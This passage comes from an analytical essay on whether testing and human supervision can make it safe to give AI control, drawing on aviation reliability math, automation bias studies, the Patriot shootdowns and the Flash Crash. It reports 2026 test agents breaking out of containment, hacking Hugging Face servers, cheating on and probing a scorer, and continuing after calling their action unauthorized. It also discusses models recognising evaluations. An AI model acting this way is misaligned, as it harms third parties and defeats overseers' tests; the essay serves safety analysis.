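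**Military** work offers the least public evidence for the premise. Narayanan and Kapoor leave it out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. That limit is reasonable in an essay about the economy, but it is a problem for a premise about dangerous work, which includes the use of weapons. By late 2026 general-purpose models had entered military intelligence and planning, including in the campaign against Iran. Formally, the models only advise, summarising reports or comparing options before an officer gives the order. But an officer who sees only the reports that a model selected has less room to disagree with it than a radiologist who can see the whole scan. Keep the Future Human argues that AI in weapons and command systems must be trustworthy and secure, "which current AI simply is not". Armed forces evidently found it good enough for planning,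 and because so much of the work is secret, outsiders cannot check which uses were tested or whether the models only advise.

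## Can testing show that a powerful system is safe to put in control?

Testing is central to the argument that no one would hand over control. Pinker scoffed in 2019 at the idea that engineers would "hand total control of the physical world to untested machines", and he is probably right that few would. But a machine can pass its tests and still be unsafe, so his argument holds only if the tests reveal the faults that make a machine unsafe.

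Tests are good at finding common faults if the tester uses the system roughly as its customers will. If a program gets one case in a hundred wrong, a tester who tries 300 cases has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. Rare faults are much harder to find, and in safety-critical work a rare fault can kill people.

### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose that a system has passed *n* trials without a failure, and that each trial carries the same unknown chance of failure, *p*. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. If *p* were large, the record would be a remarkable fluke, so the tester can rule large values out. By convention, statisticians rule out any value that would produce the record less than one time in twenty. The borderline value satisfies

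(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and for large *n* this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. A thousand clean trials therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the system fails less than about three times in a thousand. They cannot show anything stronger, however good the system really is.

Aviation needs far stronger claims than that. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aircraft, *AC 25.1309-1B*, grades failures by their consequences and gives a permitted rate for each grade. The last two columns of the table below give the failure-free test time that the 3/n rule would require.

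| Grade of failure | Typical effect | Permitted rate per flight hour | Test time, one copy | Test time, 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| Major | Possible injuries, crew less able to cope | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| Hazardous | A small number of deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
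| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

For a catastrophic failure, 3/n equals one in a billion when *n* is three billion, and three billion hours is about 340,000 years.

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated an even longer testing time for a stricter target in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If the chance of failure were one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, a tester would wait on average more than 1.1 million years to see one failure with one computer, or 114 years with ten thousand. Manufacturers could rarely afford to test more than ten at once.

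Repairing faults as they turn up gets slower, because each repair leaves behind faults that are rarer and so take longer to find. In one experiment, a program still failed on 98 per cent of inputs after engineers had removed one bug, and on fewer than one in a thousand after they had removed six. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would by itself take hundreds of thousands of years.

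Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, reached a similar conclusion in 1993. If a tester initially treats every failure rate as equally likely and the system runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is t/(t + s). After a year without failure, it therefore has only an even chance of running for another year without failing. Much greater confidence requires either an enormous amount of testing or good reasons to have trusted the system before testing began.

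An AI company can run a million copies of a model at once, which would accumulate three billion hours in about four months. For a task like reading eye photographs, that advantage could be decisive. But each trial needs a realistic situation and a reliable way to judge the result, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that testing an input often takes much longer than running it, because someone has to work out whether the answer is correct. A specialist can grade a photograph in minutes. To find out whether a system would run a country's electricity well for ten years, testers would have to wait ten years or trust a simulation.

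The requirement is even harder to meet for a system with sole control. Suppose people would accept a one in ten thousand chance per century that the machine would do something irreversible to all of them. By the 3/n rule, they would need thirty thousand centuries without such an event to show that it met this standard.

### How aviation gets its assurance

Airliners are very safe, although no manufacturer has tested a flight computer for 340,000 years. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from a target of less than one accident from system failures in ten million flight hours. They assumed that a large aircraft has about a hundred kinds of failure that could cause an accident, and divided the target equally among them. The FAA tells manufacturers that such numbers supplement engineering judgement and do not replace it.

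Most of the assurance comes from how manufacturers design the aircraft. The most important rule is that no single failure may be catastrophic, so a manufacturer has to assume that any one part will fail on any flight, however unlikely, and show that the aircraft can survive it. Backup systems help if they are separate enough that one failure doesn't spread to the next. Warnings to the crew and limits on the damage a failed part can do also help. The FAA considers any one of these techniques seldom adequate by itself.

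Software needs something more, because it doesn't wear out like a pump and its faults are present from the first day. Manufacturers therefore follow a planned process, which the FAA calls development assurance, to catch mistakes in the requirements, design and code. They can also cite service experience, the record of comparable equipment on other aircraft, if they can show that the comparison is valid.

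The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a manufacturer applies these methods badly. Boeing let the aircraft's flight software act on a reading from one sensor, and in both crashes the reading was false. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to emphasise clearer documentation of failure modes and pilot response times.

Backups are also less reliable for software than for hardware. Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so engineers tried having separate teams write different versions. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known experiment, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average a version failed on about seven inputs in ten thousand, but versions failed together far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Evidently programmers working separately can still make the same mistakes. Such common-cause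 failures are very hard to measure in a good system. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in ten billion hours. The true figure could be once in ten million, and a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal the difference.

Butler and Finelli predicted in 1993 that, without a major change in methods, disasters would become more frequent as computers took over life-critical work. This was too pessimistic about airliners, which now carry much more software and have become safer. But aviation had strict regulators, slow-changing designs and decades of accident reports to learn from.

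AI developers can borrow only some of this. An engineer can trace a requirement for flight software to the lines of code that meet it. A large language model has no such lines, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can yet read those numbers well enough to certify them. Service experience is weaker evidence when companies replace their models every few months. The design rules are more useful, because engineers can limit what a model can change even if they don't understand how it works.

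The rule about single failures supports Pinker's conclusion better than testing does. A machine with sole control is a single element whose failure nothing else can correct, so an engineer who followed the aviation rule would reject it before running any tests, and no test record could change that. If AI companies worked to aviation's standards, there would be good reason to expect that none of them would give a machine sole control. Whether they do work that way depends on the companies and the laws they work under, and can't be determined by testing a machine.

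### Russell's chip and the world around it

In their 2020 debate, Pinker recommended thorough testing, which Russell called "a pretty optimistic idea" for a system more powerful than the whole human race. In the Future of Life Institute transcript, Russell argues that engineers can't reliably test even ordinary products. He says Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and missed a fault that made some answers wrong. The fault, which became public in 1994, was in division, but his point still holds. Intel estimated that the chip got about one random division in nine billion wrong, so a tester would have needed about 27 billion random divisions for a 95 per cent chance of catching the fault.

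Russell said that formal verification would have found the Pentium error. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a design meets its specification for every possible input, whereas a test tries only a sample of them. Chip makers became more willing to use it, partly because of that error, but he said that software developers, particularly in the United States, still considered it very difficult.

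Even a perfect proof about software usually covers only how its inputs lead to its outputs. If a system acts in the world, people also need to know how the world will respond. For example, a navigation app might give every driver the fastest route. Each answer can be correct when the app gives it, but a village street can still fill up with lorries because thousands of drivers received the same answer. To discover this in a test, engineers would have to simulate the drivers as well as the app. Russell thought testing a superhuman system would mean simulating the entire world and all the ways the system could use it. Control engineers can prove results about a machine together with its surroundings, but he said they can do this only for a few very simple cases.

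Pinker thought the same complexity would limit the machine. He expected any real system of this kind to show "various forms of error and stupidity", and gave that as a reason not to empower it.

Pinker is right that no machine will foresee everything, and Russell agreed that it was nonsense to imagine a system predicting someone's life a century ahead. But a fallible machine can still be impossible to test adequately, because testers have to find every serious way it could go wrong, and it could fail through any one they miss. Pinker's point that a machine has to learn from slow experiments is also weaker for experiments run inside computers, where a program can see the result in a fraction of a second. His reply is a much better argument against handing over control than a defence of testing, because if a system will make errors that nobody can find beforehand, a clean test record is a poor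 reason to trust it.

### Tests under the wrong conditions

The 3/n rule applies only when the trials resemble real use. The eye-screening system IDx-DR missed more cases in clinics than in the laboratory, and the gap can be much larger. Suppose a system passes a million trials, so that by the rule, its failure rate should be below three in a million. In real use, one case in a thousand is of a kind the testers didn't anticipate, and the system gets half of those wrong. Its true failure rate is then at least one in two thousand, more than 160 times the supposed limit. Another million trials of the same kind would make the testers more confident in their estimate without correcting it.

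Aircraft manufacturers test equipment under conditions at least as severe as those in use. The FAA expects them to qualify it for the temperatures, vibration and other conditions it will meet, and meteorologists have a fairly good idea of how turbulent the air can get. Nobody has a similar list of conditions for a general-purpose AI system, which can receive almost any request.

Testers can't easily reproduce the conditions of sole control. A company can learn a lot about a deputy manager by watching her work, but she knows that the manager can overrule her. A system under test is in the same position as long as people can stop it and undo what it has done. The only complete test of how it would behave with sole control would be to give it sole control. Giving it a little more authority after each good year is a sensible way to collect evidence, but it doesn't test sole control.

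### Tests that a system can recognise

In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution during the test. The cars had passed for years. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring the exhaust on the road.

Volkswagen's engineers programmed that behaviour deliberately, but an AI system could acquire something similar by accident. Training rewards whatever scores well, so a system that can tell when someone is scoring it may learn to behave better then. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, by Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. That finding alone does not show that models behave differently when they recognise a test.

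If a system did use it, the clean record would lose much of its value. Suppose that the system misbehaves in a share *f* of ordinary cases, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share *r* of tests. The tester will then see misbehaviour at a rate of only f(1 − r), so *n* clean trials show no more than

f < 3 / (n(1 − r))

If the system recognises nine in ten tests as tests, a thousand clean trials provide only as much evidence as a hundred it doesn't recognise. If it recognises every test, the formula gives no limit, however many trials are run.

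Testers can respond by making tests more realistic or by checking the system during ordinary use, as the researchers did with the diesel cars. Tests are most realistic when they take place in the real world, and in 2026 some did so without their designers' permission.

### The test incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test of how well several of the company's models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI was running the test partly to decide which safeguards its products needed, and the models had fewer safeguards than the company applies to public versions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company had not intended to release.

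The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also entered a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, and gained access to OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and its investigators linked it to the intrusion on 20 July and notified Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July. In Singal's version, OpenAI instead learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, but in both accounts Hugging Face noticed it first.

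OpenAI could have known much sooner that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs of this. One team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. When agents caused an outage in early July, the managers who dealt with it did not grasp the significance of what that team had seen. They fixed the faults they knew about and let the tests resume. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, eleven days before the alarm.

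METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal its answers. OpenAI's account fits this. Most of the agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but some had read that the scorer would also check how they found it, and had told the others. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents' efforts gained them nothing. Like the diesel cars, they had adapted their behaviour to the test, but they relied on false information about how it worked.

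Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the two groups to investigate only the period from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but leaves out the warnings in May and June and most of the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The public therefore has to rely mostly on OpenAI to explain why it failed to act on the warnings.

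None of this looks much like a bid for power. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The incident is consistent with Pinker's long-held view that intelligence doesn't bring a will to dominate. It is harder to reconcile with his claim that an intelligent machine would understand what people meant and so avoid disastrous side effects. OpenAI quotes an agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, then carried on. Such reasoning may not show why a model acts as it does, but this agent had at least identified the rule it was breaking.

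The design of the test probably made things worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some took more risks the longer they worked. Testers should want to know what a persistent system does when it runs out of legitimate options, but such a test needs unusually strong containment, and the containment here was weak.

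Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents in which models being tested reached real systems outside the test, so the problem extends beyond one laboratory.

A defender of testing can count the July incident as a partial success. The tests revealed a dangerous tendency in a model the public had never used, the damage was limited, and people shut the agents down. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and says it has since strengthened its safeguards and delayed some training. Without the tests, the same behaviour might have appeared first in a product with millions of users.

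Hugging Face never agreed to take part in the test, yet it suffered much of the harm. Testing a system before giving it control is safe only if the system can't do serious damage during the test. A flight computer on a bench can't, but these agents took control of other people's servers while OpenAI was still finding out what they could do.

The tests gave OpenAI valuable information, but only because the escape was survivable. With a more capable system, the testers would need to trust the containment before they had any results showing how strong it should be. Laboratories that handle deadly viruses have the same problem, and they build the containment first. But an AI system might look for weaknesses in its containment, which a virus doesn't do.

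OpenAI's planned fixes include more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access, and much more computing power for monitoring what its models write as they reason, so that it can intervene sooner. The company also wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents, which act much faster than a human supervisor can read.

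## How well do human supervisors catch a machine's mistakes?

Supervising a machine is hard for reasons besides its speed. Some decisions take effect before anyone could judge them, but many leave a person minutes or hours to think. If human supervision works anywhere, it should work for those slower decisions.

A supervisor with plenty of time still needs four things to catch a machine's mistakes. For example, a pharmacist checking prescriptions drafted by a hospital's software needs information that didn't come from the software, such as what the patient says about his allergies. She also needs enough pharmacology to recognise a bad dose, the authority to refuse it, and assurance that she won't be penalised for refusing. If her manager counts late prescriptions but nobody counts the poisonings she prevented, she will probably learn to approve what the software drafts.

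Most rules on supervision grant authority, because a regulator can do that in one sentence. The other three take money and effort, but the premise that people supervise the system and can stop it depends on them as much as on authority.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers who think the operators of an industrial plant are unreliable automate everything they can. This leaves the operators with the jobs the designers couldn't automate, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

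Human supervisors lose their skill without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a rusty one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. Those who ran a plant by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who steps in suddenly hasn't had time to do this. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Some managers make operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

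Operators get less practice at stepping in as machines become more reliable. Suppose a plant needs a person to step in once every thousand hours. An operator who works 1,600 hours a year will do so about eight times in five years. If engineers make the plant ten times as reliable, she can expect to step in less than once over the same period. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

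Bainbridge saw a further problem when a computer makes better decisions than people do. The operator can't check those decisions by reworking them in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also suggested that engineers build machines that fail obviously, and that decide by methods and at a speed people can follow, even where other methods work better. A closely regulated industry will pay for some of this. Airline pilots, for example, regularly rehearse engine failures that most of them never meet. But a superhuman machine that used only methods its supervisor could follow would lose much of what made people want it.

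### Automation bias in the laboratory

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it well enough, can appear even when the supervisor has good information. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flying task with and without a computer's help. The participants were 80 student volunteers (Aviation Today, *Blindly Following the Computer*, 2000). All had instruments that were always right, and half also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions.

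The computer was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to report an event, its users responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for people with instruments alone. Psychologists call this kind of mistake an omission error. When the computer recommended something wrong, its users followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the instruments contradicted it, which is called a commission error. The results of the group without the computer show that the instruments were good enough and that students could read them, but the computer's users made less use of the same instruments.

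Professional pilots also make both kinds of error. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed, and found that they tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. A supervisor's honest report that she checked the machine is therefore weak evidence that she did.

Even a small inconvenience can discourage people from correcting a machine's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

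Reliance on AI also varies with how much people know about it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could usually change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after an estimated 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But the recommendations were often right, so these rates don't show who relied on AI wrongly.

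### When the machine is better than its supervisor

Adding a person can make a good machine worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and both together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

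Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

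Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In over 95 per cent of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision, as a supervisor would.

Newer AI has not changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to review 420 papers on generative AI and found a slightly larger loss (g = −0.35) in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone. The agents may have made errors that the researchers' small audits missed, but trials with physicians point the same way. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that doctors who used a language model did not automatically outperform the model alone.

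A superhuman machine would, by definition, be the better of the two at nearly everything. Suppose it gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. Its supervisor stops a share *c* of the bad decisions, but also blocks a share *w* of the good ones. She reduces the number of mistakes only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose a machine errs once in a thousand decisions and its human supervisor catches 40 per cent of those errors. To prevent more mistakes than she causes, she has to block fewer than one good decision in 2,500, and few people are that accurate.

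But this treats every mistake as equally bad. Wrongly blocking a good decision may delay it by a day, while a bad decision that gets through could destroy a city. With the same figures, a supervisor who wrongly blocks one good decision in a hundred is worth having if a bad decision does more than about 25 times the harm of a delay. The averages therefore don't justify removing people from irreversible decisions, although this supervisor would miss 60 per cent of the machine's errors.

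### Supervising AI agents

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), people caught about 40 per cent of an AI agent's mistakes. The 36 participants each supervised the agent as it wrote short programs for them in six tasks. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The faults were planted, and participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run their own tests and question the agent.

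The participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which the researchers had a result. In 79 per cent of the misses, they rated their confidence in the program at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of hidden faults and beginners 17 per cent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

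A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed half of the hidden faults that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only one of the eleven that came after one faultless task in between. Eleven is a tiny sample, but Bainbridge's account of attention would predict the drop.

These were volunteers working on small exercises, and professionals reviewing code they will have to maintain may do better. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks like these. Real agents also do much longer jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing the finished output, and need to follow the work as it happens. That is a lot to expect of supervisors who may stop reviewing altogether. One person whom Dissanayake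 and colleagues interviewed scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The stakes are far higher when soldiers supervise machines. The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects in the sky, classifies them and fires missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* dates the incidents to March and April 2003.

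According to MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), one officer in a Patriot crew identifies the target and decides whether to engage it, and an assistant helps to follow the tracks and fires the missile. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming towards their own battery. They sent the coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, they had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited instead of firing, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

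The software mistook the F-18 for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), nobody had decided to fire when an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, described the Patriot missile system's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and said that its operators had been trained to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but the batteries faced only nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft made 41,000 flights.

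The Patriot was reliable by one measure and still dangerous to its own side. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, so it left 99.995 per cent of the flights alone. But those two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the eleven targets engaged, which matches the rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives. An operator who thought only about the first figure would trust an alarm. Because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, the operator had reason to want a second source before firing.

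The crews had the authority to hold fire, but they lacked most of what a supervisor needs. The board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the identification system, which had also performed poorly in training exercises. Links to other radars were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the air. Holding fire was also risky, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed the crew.

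The board recommended repairing the identification system, sharing more data among air defences and giving aircraft safe corridors home. It also wanted a protocol with "more operator oversight and control", which would require new software, displays and training. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that the Army laboratory's team wanted the Army to re-examine how much expertise a crew needs.

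The board judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles because it engaged all nine and none of them did any damage, and nobody proposed switching the automation off. People can also overrule a machine that is right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, recall that in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot the plane down, killing all 290 people aboard.

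### Rules that rely on a supervisor

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and overrule or stop the system. For most uses of systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

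Companies originally had to comply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws cover, such as lifts.

The US rule for weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase doesn't specify a level or require a person to approve each shot. The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. It exempts certain supervised defences of manned bases against missile attack, a role close to the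 Patriot's. Kahn and colleagues still cited the 2023 version as US policy in May 2026. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, by a former chief AI officer of a US intelligence agency, urges the Pentagon to hold general-purpose models to the same standard.

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they generally assume people can oversee algorithms in ways that, according to the evidence, they can't. An agency can then justify adopting a flawed algorithm because a person is there to correct it, and can blame that person when she doesn't. Green would require the agency, before adopting an algorithm, to show that it suits the task and that the proposed supervision works.

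Green's criticism applies closely to the Patriot. Each battery had a trained officer with the power to refuse, so an inspector who checked only whether a human was in charge would have passed it. His criticism puts the burden of proof on whoever relies on a supervisor, who has to show how often she catches the errors that matter. It doesn't show that supervision is useless, and Green doesn't propose abolishing it.

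### What helps a supervisor

In a later study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions from the machine, but overlooked just as many problems when the machine failed to flag them. Awareness therefore seems to do little to prevent the errors that are hardest to notice, which is a problem for a law that requires supervisors to remain aware of the bias.

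Kahn and colleagues offer the most encouraging evidence. They repeated the aircraft test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. The cadets were also better at the task itself. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference in skill, but they can't prove that training caused it. The cadets were no better at accepting good advice, which both groups rejected in about 45 per cent of trials.

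An interface can make people more or less likely to rely on a machine's bad advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. It also reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when the person can easily check the answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with a language model's help. But when its advice came with a supporting citation, the share of wrong advice they resisted fell from 92 to 35 per cent. A superhuman machine would also be more persuasive than people, and could presumably supply convincing citations.

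Limiting supervisors' workload should help, because people rely more on a machine when they are short of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found this effect among people assessing pathology images, and found that those with more professional experience relied on the machine less. But buyers often want automation so that fewer people can make more decisions. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using twenty people and the Maven targeting system performed about as well as a cell that had needed more than two thousand people in the 2003 Iraq war. A strict limit on decisions per person would give up much of that saving in staff.

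In a later study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, two-person crews missed as many problems and followed as much bad advice as people working alone. Two people who look at the same screen and trust the same machine can fail for the same reason. The EU's requirement that two people confirm a match separately is better designed, but if each reviewer missed 61 per cent of hidden faults, as the programmers did, even two fully independent reviewers would both miss 37 per cent of them (0.61²).

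Holding supervisors accountable for their mistakes may not work. Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt responsible checked the automation more and made fewer errors, which suggests selecting supervisors who already feel that way.

Dividing the work may help more than any of these. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 review, people and AI did better together when each handled different parts of the task, although this was only a correlation. A person might use her own sources to decide whether a system may act at all, and leave the details to the machine. She would then have fewer decisions to make and a better chance of understanding each one.

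An employer can also measure a supervisor's performance directly. Airport managers insert images of weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners examine, which keeps the screeners alert and shows how many weapons they miss. A company could likewise plant faults in an AI agent's work, which would give it the evidence that Green asks for. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often on purpose, because its operators would stop trusting it. Planted faults may avoid this problem if supervisors know to expect them. As with other tests, a good score would apply only to the kinds of mistake that people had thought to plant.

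## What can check a decision that must be made in seconds across the world?

Planted faults and better training help a supervisor only if she has time to use what she has learned. The time budget is the time between the start of a fault and irreversible harm. A check prevents the harm only if

time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time budget

If a bath takes twenty minutes to fill, someone who checks it every five minutes can prevent a flood. If it filled in ten seconds, those checks would come too late, and the owner would have to rely on an overflow pipe installed years earlier.

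Machines can communicate much faster than people can think. Light covers about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre, so a signal can travel 20,000 kilometres, half the distance round the Earth, in about a tenth of a second. Indirect routes and equipment add some delay, but rarely as much as a second. A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and far longer to judge whether to press it.

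The number of decisions is as much of a problem as their speed. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a second and a reviewer can check one a minute, she sees one in 600,000. Reviewing 1 per cent of them would take 6,000 people working at once, or about 25,000 working forty-hour weeks if the system never stopped.

Checking a random sample can still reveal a common fault, but slowly. If one decision in a thousand is wrong, a reviewer who checks one a minute will take about 1,000 minutes on average to find the first bad one. In those 17 hours, the system will have made 600,000 others like it.

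Four accidents since 2010 show what people can and can't do when they have little time to act. The programs involved mostly followed simple rules, so the harm came from their speed and reach rather than from great intelligence.

### The Flash Crash, May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. As head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, Schapiro (2010) told the Senate that the Dow Jones index was already down about 3.9 per cent at 2.42 p.m. It then lost another 573 points, or 5.49 per cent, in five minutes.

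*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US regulators CFTC and SEC, traces much of the fall to a program that a fund manager was using to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. The manager had set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about twenty minutes, whereas an earlier one of the same size had taken more than five hours.

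Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon much of it came from high-speed traders passing the same contracts back and forth. As a result, the program sold faster when few people wanted to buy. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45. In the same period, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts, while those increasing theirs bought only about 50,000, which left other traders to absorb the rest.

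At 2.45 and 28 seconds, just after the price of E-Minis hit its low for the day, an automatic rule on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in them for five seconds. IFM (2011), an educational body for the futures industry, explains that the rule prevents a chain of automatic sell orders from pushing the price outside a set range. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not carry any out. When trading resumed, selling eased, more buyers appeared, and the price began to recover, although the fund manager's program went on selling until 2.51.

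Five seconds is far too short for a person to work out why a market is falling, but the rule that triggered the pause only had to measure the price. The pause gave traders' programs, and perhaps a few alert people, a chance to place buy orders. The timing makes it likely that the pause caused the recovery, though a single case can't prove it.

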